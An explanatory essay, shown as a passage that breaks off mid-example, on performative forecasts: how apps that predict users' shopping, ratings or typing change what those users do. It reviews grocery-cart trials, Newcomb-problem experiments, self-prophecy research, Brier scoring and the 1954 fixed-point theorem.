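# Forecasts that change what people do: accuracy and manipulation in tools that predict their users' behaviour

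## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it forecasts?

A performative forecast is a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative, because those people, or a bank or doctor who deals with them, can read the forecast and act differently. Weather forecasts are not, since predicting rain does not affect whether it rains. Economists and sociologists have studied the effect since the 1920s, mainly in markets, elections and banking. Many consumer apps now produce it on a small scale by predicting what each user will buy, watch or type next and showing that user the prediction.

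Suppose a grocery app shows a household every Friday the 20 items that its model rates most likely to be in that week's order. The household looks at the list, then orders 14 of the items. The hit rate, the share of forecast items that the user then buys, is 70 percent. The household would have ordered some of those 14 items without the list, but may have ordered others because of it. Nobody can tell from the order alone which are which.

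### How a shopping forecaster works

Researchers call the task next-basket recommendation. In *An empirical study of next-basket recommendations*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) write it as b_t = f(C_t, u), where u is the user, C_t is the sequence of that user's earlier baskets, and the model f produces the next basket b_t, usually as a ranked list. The name is slightly misleading, because researchers score the recommendations as predictions, by checking whether the items appear in the user's actual next basket.

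Forecasts of a shopper's next basket get most of their accuracy from habit. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2023) splits each basket into repeat items, which the user has bought before, and explore items, which are new to them. Repeat items made up 59.7 percent of the target baskets in data from the delivery service Instacart, but only 18.8 percent in data from a Chinese grocery store. The simplest personal forecasting rule lists the items a user has bought most often. On a list of 20, this rule could fill about 90 percent of the slots for Instacart users and 80 percent for the Chinese shoppers, and Li and colleagues filled the rest with general bestsellers. In many settings, counting rules like this one beat the deep-learning models in the comparison.

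Commercial versions are not much more elaborate. The Dutch supermarket Albert Heijn launched one very like the Friday list. In *Albert Heijn Adds 'Intelligent Shopping List' To Online Service*, Harford (2017) describes customers checking a predicted list, then adding or removing products. Picnic, an online supermarket, ranks each customer's past purchases with a model called CARP (Customer Article Rebuy Prediction). Its inputs include how often a customer rebuys an item and how regularly they shop. According to Sluijter (2024), in *Generating your shopping list with AI*, the average Picnic customer has bought at most 200 of the shop's more than 30,000 products, and more than half of the shopping is repeat behaviour. The models Picnic tested often did ten times better on repeat items than on new ones. For new items, a fixed list of the shop's 30 most popular products often beat a neural network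 with a couple of million parameters.

So a list of 20 items will consist mostly of things the household buys anyway, which limits how much the list can change what it buys. If an item already has a 95 percent chance of being bought, listing it can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. Listing can make a bigger difference for occasional purchases, like the coffee that goes into every third order.

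### Hidden and shown forecasts

Li and colleagues tested their models on orders that shoppers had already placed, so no shopper saw the forecasts being tested. Picnic's test also used past orders, but CARP was already ranking products in the Picnic app. If the test orders were placed after CARP's launch, some customers had shopped from a list that CARP ranked, which may partly explain its winning score.

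A forecast is hidden if the tool records it but shows it to nobody who could act on it, and shown if the user sees it before acting. Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts, so a hidden forecast has none. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the distinction between hidden and shown forecasts to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who called them private and public predictions.

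A forecast is self-fulfilling if showing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating if showing it makes that outcome less likely. For example, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain video and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the forecast is self-negating. Households can respond in either way. Someone who sees eggs on the list may order them, while someone who sees crisps there for the fourth week running may be embarrassed into leaving them out.

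The traffic case depends on what many people expect each other to do, whereas someone reading a shopping list doesn't have to guess what other households will do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models two sorts of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Expectations defeat themselves in a population of hermits, as in traffic jams, and fulfil themselves in a population of trackers, as in bank runs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the related point that the economists worried about one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model issues a separate prediction for each person, and each prediction can change that person's behaviour.

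A single expression covers all these cases. Write ŷ for the forecast and y for the outcome. The response function R gives the outcome that follows from each forecast that might be shown:

y = R(ŷ)

For a yes-or-no outcome such as buying eggs, let p be the probability that the app displays and R(p) the probability that the household buys eggs after seeing p. Suppose the household has a 0.60 chance of buying eggs when the forecast is hidden. If R(p) is 0.60 for every p, there is no performativity. If the display "eggs, 80 percent" raises the chance to 0.70, then R(0.80) = 0.70. The uplift, which is the chance of an action when the forecast is shown minus the chance when it is hidden, is 0.10. This forecast is self-fulfilling and also wrong, since the app displayed 0.80 and the chance was 0.70. If the display had lowered the chance to 0.50, the forecast would have been self-negating.

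Many shopping lists show only item names, so for them R has just two inputs, listed and not listed. Leaving an item off is then also a kind of forecast. A household that follows the list may forget dishwasher tablets because they weren't on it.

### How a forecast acts on its reader

A list can change an order in at least four ways. The simplest is by reminding the customer, as when a household has run out of washing powder and would have forgotten to buy it if it weren't on the list. The second is by saving effort, since tapping a listed item is easier than searching a large shop for it. Gopuff, an American delivery company, has built a feature called Go around both. Launched in June 2026, Go suggests a cart as soon as a customer opens the app, using order history, location and time of day, and a returning customer can check out with one tap. The company's co-CEO, Yakir Gola, described the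 remaining friction in shopping as "the thinking, the deciding, the remembering."

Both routes would work even if a neighbour had typed the list at random, because any item on it would still jog the household's memory and be one tap away. Prediction matters here only because it fills the list with items the household is likely to accept.

The other two routes depend on the household taking the list as a forecast. First, the household treats the list as a guide to what is normal for it. A couple unsure whether to buy wine this week sees two bottles on the list, assumes that is their usual amount, and orders two. Second, the household defers to the list because it supposes that an app with years of its orders can predict its needs better than it can. If someone told the household that the list was random, these two effects should fade, but the reminder and the saved effort should remain.

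Medicine provides good evidence that belief in an expert's expectation can bring about the expected result. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counts the placebo response as a case of this, since patients feel less pain when someone they assume to be an expert leads them to believe they have received a painkiller. He also describes an operation for angina, a heart condition, that at first seemed impressively good at reducing pain. Placebo surgery later showed that the operation had no physical effect, but it relieved pain less than the original operation had. Biggs attributes this difference to the enthusiasm of surgeons who treated patients "for real". Because pain relief is an automatic response and ordering coffee is a choice, the size of the effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in shopping.

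Biggs adds a condition that bears on the authority route. He counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved mistake the cause and think the belief came true because it was right all along. A household could easily make this mistake by ordering from the list, concluding that the list was right again, and trusting the next one more.

Other forecasts affect a person's outcome through someone else's actions. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. This can happen even if the applicant never sees the score. The score is still not a hidden forecast, because the bank sees it and acts on it.

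*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital cases in which forecasts have opposite effects. When a model predicts that a patient will probably be back in hospital soon after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return, so the forecast is self-negating, as the hospital wants. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction, but not whether treatment would have worked. Patients in these cases, like borrowers who cannot ignore their interest rate, have less say than the household, which can ignore its shopping list.

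### Where the idea came from

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and he concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from a 1948 essay of that name by the American sociologist Merton. His parable is a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, and he contrasted it with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can affect. Merton applied the term only to prophecies that start out false, but here it covers any forecast that raises the chance of its own outcome, however likely that outcome was beforehand. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately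 Herbert Simon, answered pessimists such as Morgenstern by proving that under mild conditions some published forecast will still come true. Statistics and machine learning mostly continued to assume that predictions do not affect the process that generates the data. That changed in 2020 with the first version of the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, who allowed the data to depend on which model is in use. They defined a model's performative risk as its expected error on the behaviour that arises once it is in use.

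### Scoring a probability

We need a way to score forecasts before we can talk about their expected error. A list of predicted items without probabilities is either right or wrong. A probability forecast, such as "eggs, 60 percent", gives more information, but a single order cannot prove it right or wrong. There are two common ways to check such forecasts.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the app made 50 forecasts of 80 percent over a few months and the household bought the item in 40 of those cases, the frequency is 40/50 = 0.80 and the app is calibrated at that level. If the household bought the item in 46 cases, the frequency is 0.92 and the stated probabilities were 12 points too low. When the household has seen the forecasts, that gap could come from a poor model or from the list's effect on what the household bought.

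The second is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score for several forecasts is the average of their squared gaps, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Say the app gives milk a probability of 0.9, eggs 0.6 and coffee 0.2, and the household buys milk and eggs but not coffee. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.07. An app that gave every item 0.5 would score 0.25.

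Unlike calibration, the Brier score depends on how well an app separates the items a household will buy from those it won't. Suppose the household buys 50 of 100 items. An app that gives every item a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another app gives 0.9 to 50 items, of which the household buys 45, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which it buys 5. This app is also calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.25.

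A little algebra shows what the score rewards. If the true chance of a purchase is q and the app states p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the app's error, which is zero when p equals q. The second is the unpredictability of the behaviour. It is 0.25 for a purchase with a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.9, and improving the forecast cannot remove it while q stays fixed.

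That condition holds for the weather. Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while working at the US Weather Bureau, whose forecasts don't affect the chance of rain. When a grocery app shows its forecast, q is R(p), so the forecast can change both terms. In the egg example, a hidden forecast of 0.60 is exactly right and has an expected score of 0 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. When the app shows a forecast of 0.80, the household buys eggs with a chance of 0.70, and the expected score is 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.22. The shown forecast is off by ten percentage points but gets the better (lower) score, because the household has become slightly easier to predict.

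## Do people do what a forecast says they will do?

The ten-point rise in the egg example is made up. The closest real figure comes from a trial of online grocery carts, in which putting items in the cart beforehand roughly doubled the share of shoppers who bought them. Most other experiments have found smaller effects. Few experiments have tested what happens when a household reads a forecast of its own shopping, so most of the evidence comes from related cases: carts that someone else has filled, games against a computer that has supposedly predicted the player's choices, questions that ask people to predict their own behaviour, predicted star ratings, and keyboards that suggest the next word.

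### Prefilled carts

In *Effect of Financial Incentives and Default Options on Food Choices of Adults*, Rummo and colleagues (2023) asked 2,744 Americans to shop for a week's groceries in an experimental online store. All of them received food assistance through the federal SNAP programme or had done so in the past. Each had a budget based on household size, but nobody paid for the groceries. About a quarter, chosen at random, shopped in the ordinary store. The rest got half-price fruit and vegetables, a cart that already held some fruit and vegetables tailored to them, or both.

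Among shoppers without a discount, 93.4 percent of those with a prefilled cart bought default items, meaning items that were in the cart when they arrived. Without a prefilled cart, 45.8 percent picked those items themselves, a difference of 47.6 percentage points. Among shoppers with the discount, 95.5 percent bought default items with a prefilled cart and 52.9 percent without one.

These percentages count everyone who bought at least one default item, according to a summary of a talk by Rummo in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds September 15, 2023* (2023). The cart held one fruit and one vegetable, according to TechTarget's *Financial Incentives Drive Healthy Behavior Change in Online Grocery Retail*, so a shopper who kept only one of them still counted.

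It is less clear how the researchers tailored the items. TechTarget mentions spending data from SNAP households in one place and the participants' own purchase history in another. Rummo's remarks in the talk suggest a simpler method, a survey question in which people chose the item they bought most from five options. These accounts could be consistent if the options came from national data and each shopper then picked one. The trial's registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *Impact of Behavioral Economic Strategies on Low-Income Older Adults' Food Choices*, contains no tailoring rule. If the survey answers determined what went in the cart, the cart was based on a crude forecast that, for example, someone who usually buys bananas would buy them again.

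The uplift would probably be smaller in a real shop, because participants didn't have to pay for or eat any unwanted spinach they kept, although it did use up some of their pretend budget. The effect on the whole basket was also smaller than the effect on the default items. Prefilling the cart raised the share of spending that went on eligible fruit and vegetables by 7.8 percentage points, against an average of 20.5 percent across all participants. Halving the price raised it by 4.7 points, and doing both raised it by 13.0. The difference between prefilling and the discount could be due to chance (P = .06), but prefilling, which is free, did at least roughly as well as an expensive price cut.

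Earlier trials of prefilled carts were much smaller. Coffino and colleagues ran three pilots, which Hollis-Hansen, Tan and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Feasibility and implementation of a grocery shopping intervention for adults*. In the first, undergraduates did a hypothetical shop, and those who started from a nutritious prefilled cart chose more nutrient-dense food and fewer calories than those who had a nutrition lesson. The other two pilots, one lasting a single session and the other five weeks, recruited people who used food pantries, and the prefilled carts again did better than the lesson.

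Hollis-Hansen and colleagues then tested the idea on weekly grocery shopping in and around Buffalo, New York. Their 65 participants had type 2 diabetes or a raised risk of it, and all received healthy recipes. One group shopped in person, another shopped online, and a third group of 23 shopped online from carts that the researchers had stocked with four to nine ingredients for that week's recipes. Depending on the week, between 82 and 95 percent of the third group bought at least one of those ingredients exactly as supplied. Buying one ingredient out of as many as nine is a weak test, and the percentages don't measure the effect of stocking the carts, since people with the recipes and an empty cart would have bought some of the same things.

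The nutritional results do have a comparison group. *Effects of a grocery shopping intervention designed to improve diet adherence* (2023), the main paper on the same pilot, found that people with prefilled carts bought groceries of significantly better nutritional quality than either of the other groups. The effect was consistent during the three weeks when the researchers filled the carts. People with prefilled carts were also more likely to report using the recipes: 86 percent did, against 47 percent of the in-person shoppers and 57 percent of the other online shoppers.

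Four of the 21 people who answered the exit survey said the carts were no use to them. Some participants disliked particular recipes, and one wrote that they could not "convince anyone in my house to eat" the lentil stew. A model given that household's past orders would probably not have suggested lentils.

A later trial by some of the same researchers comes closest to a clean test with real money. The University at Buffalo announced the results in December 2025 in *Study: Family grocery purchases improved when online grocery carts were preloaded with healthy ingredients* (2025). The 69 families had children aged two to five and did most of their grocery shopping online. For two weeks, all the families received recipes matched to their stated food preferences, and half also had the ingredients preloaded into their Instacart carts. They paid for their groceries as usual and could replace any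 item. Nutritional quality improved significantly more in the families with preloaded carts than in those with only the recipes. Since both groups knew what the recipes called for, information alone can't explain the difference. Instacart supported the project, and the sample is small.

In both Buffalo trials, the ingredients came from recipes, not from a model's prediction of what the household would buy. In the Instacart trial, the researchers also told the families where the items came from, according to the registry text in BiotechHunter's *The Family Grocery Pilot*. People had no reason to take the carts for forecasts, but the carts still changed what they bought, probably by saving them effort and reminding them of items.

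### Suggestions that a shopper has to accept

A prefilled cart is a stronger intervention than a list because shoppers buy the items they ignore in a cart but not the ones they ignore on a list. The uplift of 47.6 points is therefore a poor estimate for the Friday list, and probably far too high.

Offers to swap one product for another better show what a suggestion does when the shopper has to act on it. ReachMD's *Online Grocery Swap Prompts Improve Diet Quality, Cut Carbon* (2026) describes a randomised online grocery trial with 1,201 American adults. Shoppers in the groups with prompts saw an average of 2.3 to 3.6 offers per visit and accepted about a quarter of them. Between 77 and 87 percent approved of the swaps and labels, so people evidently approved of many suggestions they didn't accept. However, it is harder to persuade shoppers to replace a product they have already chosen than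 to remind them to buy something they have run out of, such as washing powder.

The order of products on a page can also change what shoppers choose, without any message. *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions* reports a trial in which 1,088 people completed a shopping task in an experimental online supermarket. Moving some products to more prominent positions and offering swaps each reduced the saturated fat in the basket. This matters for apps like Picnic's, which rank products by how likely the customer is to buy them again. Customers see the predicted items first, even if they never think of the ranking as a forecast.

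A trial planned in New York may help show how shopping lists affect purchases, but it won't isolate the effect of reading one. *Optimizing Online Purchasing of Fruits, Vegetables, and Legumes for Low-Income Families* describes a design in which 360 families receive different combinations of three things over 12 weeks, one of them a weekly grocery list. According to a description of the same trial on Tundra Space, clicking the link to the list puts all the items in the family's cart, so a family that clicks also gets a prefilled cart. To measure the effect of the list alone, researchers would have to show a predicted list to some households, hide it from others, and start everyone with an empty cart.

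### Choosing after a machine has predicted the choice

Participants in these trials were not told that a machine had predicted their behaviour. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,305 participants, in which people were told this. The studies used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

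The player sees two boxes. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The prediction is already made and the money is already in place, but the player doesn't know what the prediction was. These are the possible payoffs:

| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
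|---|---|---|
| Player takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. Philosophers call this argument causal reasoning, because it relies on the fact that the choice can't change what Box B contains. A player who uses evidential reasoning treats the choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, this player expects 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both, so taking only Box B looks better when p is greater than 2/3.

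In the first study, 41 of 100 players gave up the sure dollar when they believed that an AI had predicted them, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second study, with 601 players, 45.0 percent gave up the dollar with a plain AI label and 15.3 percent with a random generator. Some players first had eight exchanges with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and to end by claiming to know what they would do. The chat made no difference, as 42.0 percent of those players gave up the dollar. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimated that the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. They put the cost to players at 10.7 to 42.9 percent of earnings. The range is wide because the lost dollar is a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full, but all of the money available when it is empty.

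The third study replaced the boxes with three imagined situations. In one, a company had predicted whether a job candidate would go to interviews elsewhere, and had made an offer only if it predicted the candidate would not. Across the three situations, participants gave up the sure benefit in 26.7 percent of answers when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 percent when a human expert had, and 10.6 percent when there was no prediction. The effect was therefore not unique to AI. The no-prediction versions also left out the rule that rewarded one choice, so some of the increase may have come from people learning what the company wanted. One participant declined the other interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer, although the company had already decided.

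Naito and Shirado conclude that many people treat AI as a "predictive authority" on their own behaviour, and that this narrows the futures they consider. The difference between the AI and random conditions is solid evidence that the framing changed choices, but their explanation is less certain. Players in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 or 63 percent on average, below the 67 percent that would make giving up the dollar worthwhile even on evidential reasoning. A bigger problem is that players who took one box and players who took both had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so those beliefs can't explain why they chose differently.

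The researchers recognise this and add another factor, "internal coherence", meaning a tendency to act as one expects to act. The evidence for this new psychological trait is thin. Each player chose only once, so the researchers could not measure coherence for each person. They estimated a single value for each condition, using the same choices that coherence was supposed to explain. Their model that mixed both kinds of reasoning also fitted only slightly better than a purely evidential one (712.95 against 716.01, where lower is better).

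Some players who took only Box B were trying to beat the AI. One had the impression from the chat that the AI had predicted a cautious choice of the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option." Another assumed that the AI would see a risk-averse person, and did the opposite. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing. The study counts such players among those who gave up the dollar, so the headline figure evidently includes both people who deferred to the AI and people who tried to defy it. The few selected comments don't show how common the second group was.

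The first three studies also can't show whether people follow or defy a forecast they have seen, because players knew that a prediction existed but could only guess what it was before they chose. Players stood to gain $3 if the AI had expected them to take one box, whereas a shopping app doesn't pay a household for being predictable. The studies do show that knowing about a prediction can change a choice, at least when money depends on the prediction.

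### Did the forecast come true because people saw it?

The fourth study comes closer to showing people a forecast. Its 201 players each chose five times, and after each round they learned what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The "AI" always predicted one box for half of the players and both boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 percent to 59.2 percent, even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

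The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so players who took only Box B won nothing and had an obvious reason to switch. By the last round, only 30.6 percent still took just Box B. Each switch to both boxes made the AI's prediction correct. When the AI always predicted one box, players won $3 by taking only Box B and $4 by taking both. Nobody in that group had a bad result, and the share taking only Box B stayed about level.

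One-box choices did not become more common in the group that kept seeing one-box predictions, as they should have if people were drawn towards the predictions they saw. All of the clear increase in accuracy came from the group in which players who disobeyed the forecast got nothing. The prediction was self-fulfilling because it emptied the box, and people learned from the empty box to behave as predicted. The bank's interest rate in the loan example works in a similar way, but a shopping list doesn't penalise the household for departing from it.

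Researchers could also help separate the two accounts by leaving Box B empty for five rounds without mentioning any predictor. If players switched just as quickly, the forecast would have had no effect beyond changing the money. Naito and Shirado left out a random condition in this study because, they argued, a random generator can't convey a steady expectation about someone's behaviour.

One result, however, is hard to explain by the payoffs alone. The 30.6 percent who still took only Box B in the last round is twice the 15.3 percent in the random conditions of the second study. By then these players had seen up to four rounds of feedback, and Box B had been empty every time. Some may still have hoped that the AI would start predicting that they would take only Box B. If so, believing in the predictor did affect their choices, but in a way that made its forecasts less accurate.

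Players' average estimate of the AI's accuracy hardly changed, staying near 57.6 percent. But the regression results imply that the estimate rose by about one point per round in the group where the AI was increasingly right, and fell by a little over one point per round in the other group. So people noticed how well the forecasts were doing, and gave the AI some credit for an improvement they had produced themselves. This began to meet Biggs's condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy, that people mistake the cause.

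### Asking people to predict themselves

People can also forecast their own behaviour. Asking people whether they will do something changes whether they do it, which psychologists call the self-prophecy effect or, more broadly, the question-behaviour effect. *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (Sherman, 1980) gives the classic example. Nearly half of the people asked to make a prediction said they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. When they were later asked to do it, about 31 percent of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had not. The predictions were too optimistic, but making them brought people's behaviour much closer to what they had predicted.

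A small study by Greenwald and colleagues (1987), *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People If They Expect to Vote*, found a large rise in turnout among students who had been asked to predict whether they would vote. *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (Smith, Gerber and Orlich, 2003) repeated the test with many more people and found no such effect.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, show that asking people about their future behaviour has a small to tiny average effect on what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an effect of d = 0.24, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of this size means that roughly ten more in every hundred would do it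 after being asked. The effect was larger among students and for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable. The study found little support for four popular explanations, including the idea that people act on their predictions to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency.

A later review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (2020), found an effect of 0.14 among students and only 0.05 among everyone else, or about two extra people in a hundred. The estimates from the largest groups of trials look the most reliable, and they are close to zero, at 0.04 for attending health screening and 0.05 for giving blood. The effect on flossing was 0.50, but that estimate rests on two trials with 157 people in total. For diet, the category nearest to grocery shopping, the estimate was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.68, which is compatible with no effect,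 a useful one or a harmful one.

Many of the trials also rely on self-reported behaviour. In *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, for instance, overweight adults who had answered a questionnaire about exercise later reported slightly more exercise than adults who had not (d = 0.20). The questionnaire may have changed how much they exercised, or how they remembered and described it. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared the review by Wood and colleagues with their own, which had reached a different conclusion. They judged the case for using such questions in public health to be limited.

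Questions about behaviour seem to push people towards what they think they ought to do, more strongly for healthy habits than against risky ones. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one study in which asking students about their intentions raised their reported exercise by 12 percent, and another in which asking about drinking reduced it by 18 percent. If this holds for a household that reads a predicted list, the household would buy more vegetables and perhaps fewer crisps, so the same list could be self-fulfilling for one item and self-negating for another. It is unknown whether people respond to an app's prediction as they do to their own. An app's prediction involves no promise, and a household can decide that the app is wrong.

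### Predicted ratings and suggested words

Film and music services often predict how much a user will like something and display the prediction as a number of stars. They later check the prediction against the user's own rating. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the displayed prediction. Changing it by one star moved the user's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This held for films, television shows, songs and jokes, whether the researchers invented the predictions or altered those of a real recommender.

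Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a forecast. The service predicts 4, so a hidden forecast would be off by one star. If the user sees the forecast and the average effect applies, they give the film 3.35 stars, and the error falls to 0.65. The service now seems to predict the user's taste better, but only because seeing the forecast changed the user's rating.

Poor memory can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people rated something they had watched minutes earlier. It also appeared in experiments with real money, where people named their own price for digital songs. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised the price they would pay by almost 20 percent, even after they had listened to a sample. Average ratings from other users had about as much influence as personal predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues tried seven display designs,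 and although graphics biased people less than numbers did, none of the designs removed the effect.

In these experiments, a list of top recommendations without star ratings had no discernible effect on how users rated the items, but adding the ratings brought the effect back. A bare list of 20 groceries may therefore leave the household's opinion of the coffee unchanged, whereas an app that displays "coffee, 80 percent" gives the household a number that could influence its opinion. Even the bare list could change whether the household orders the coffee, which these experiments did not measure.

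Users may also react against a number that seems absurd. Adomavicius and colleagues discuss another research group's conjecture that people shift their ratings towards earlier ones close to their own view of an item's quality, and away from ones far from it. An algorithm based on this idea made somewhat better predictions, but Adomavicius and colleagues note that experiments have not yet confirmed the psychological effect.

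Predictive text is perhaps the most common forecast, since it guesses what the user will type at almost every word. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to write captions for pictures, with keyboard suggestions switched on for some captions and off for others. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. The researchers could work out what the keyboard would have suggested even when it displayed nothing, so they could directly compare hidden forecasts with shown ones, which few studies of any forecasting tool manage to do.

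Newer systems suggest whole phrases, so they may influence writers' style as well as their vocabulary. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions initially fit the Indian participants' writing less well, but they moved it towards American styles, which made the fit closer.

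### What makes the effect large or small

Whether people follow a forecast seems to depend most on what happens if they do nothing. In the trial by Rummo and colleagues, doing nothing meant buying the default items. Without a prefilled cart, 54.2 percent of shoppers bought none of those items, compared with 6.6 percent with one. In the swap trial, doing nothing meant keeping the original product, and people turned down about three in four offers. An app can therefore greatly change how often people follow its predictions, without changing the predictions themselves, by turning a list into a cart with a single checkout button.

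Occasional purchases also leave more room for influence than staples do. If a prefilled cart closed nine tenths of the gap between each item's usual purchase rate and 100 percent, milk that the household buys in 95 percent of its orders would gain only about 4.5 percentage points, while coffee bought in every third order would gain 60. The coffee figure is surely too high for a real household, which has a good reason to delete the coffee when there is a full jar in the cupboard. Shoppers in an experiment with imaginary groceries had no such reason. Still, the comparison suggests looking for influence among the few occasional items near the bottom of the list.

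Whether the user welcomes the action also matters. People asked to predict their own behaviour change most when the behaviour is easy and they would be glad to have done it. The diabetes patients in Buffalo balked at lentils that their families wouldn't eat. This should favour tools that predict habits, because people are content to repeat most of their habits.

It is harder to tell how much trust in the forecaster matters. Knowing that an AI had made a prediction changed more choices than knowing that a wheel had been spun, and knowing that a human expert had made one changed more still. Yet players who thought the AI more accurate were not clearly more likely to give up the dollar, and eight rounds of conversation designed to make the AI seem perceptive did not increase the effect. The prefilled carts in Buffalo worked without being presented as predictions. Convenience therefore probably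 influences grocery purchases more than the forecaster's authority does, and a household that distrusts its app may still buy most of what the app suggests.

Nobody knows much about how long these effects last. Rummo and colleagues observed a single shopping trip, the families in the Instacart trial had preloaded carts for two weeks, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has followed the rating effect beyond the first session. A household that gets a list every Friday for three years might come to ignore it or stop keeping its own.

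## Can a forecast that changes behaviour still be correct?

A forecast that changes behaviour can usually still be correct. If a household's response varies smoothly with the forecast it sees, at least one forecast will still be correct after the household has seen it. Proofs from 1954 established this. Correctness is a weak standard, though, because a correct forecast may describe a habit that the forecast itself created, and it can even have a worse Brier score than any other forecast the app could have shown.

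### The 1954 theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied published price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied published election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. In both papers, the problem reduces to whether the response function R, which gives the outcome R(p) when forecast p is published, has a fixed point, meaning a p for which R(p) = p. A forecast at a fixed point is still correct after people have seen it.

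The theorem is that a fixed point exists whenever R is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. Continuity means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the response jump.

For a single forecast, the proof uses only the gap R(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no chance is below 0. At p = 1 it cannot be positive, because no chance is above 1. As p moves from 0 to 1, the gap changes without jumps from zero or more to zero or less, so it must equal zero at some p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing. If you draw R from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, the line has to touch the square's rising diagonal. For many forecasts at once, such as the prices of several goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result.

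Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that publishing a forecast adds no obstacle, in principle, to getting it right. In a line that Palacio-Vera quotes, they wrote that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions".

The cosmologist John Barrow objected, in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. He is right about yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a household buys oat milk whenever the app leaves it off the list, and never when the app lists it. Both possible forecasts are then wrong. Forecasting a probability avoids this problem. If the same household buys oat milk with probability R(p) = 1 − p when the app forecasts probability p, a forecast of 50 percent is correct but not very useful.

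*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) later limited how far the theorem applies in economics. It found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

When a fixed point exists, the proof doesn't show how to find it or how to choose between several, and it gives no reason to think a fixed point is good for the user. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast, and might never find the correct number.

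### Retraining on oat milk

In practice, companies look for the right number by retraining: they fit the model to recent data, use it, collect new data and fit it again. Suppose a household buys oat milk in 30 percent of its orders when the app shows no forecast. When the app shows a probability p, the chance becomes

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The 0.6 is the strength of the feedback. Each extra ten points on the display add six points to the chance of a purchase.

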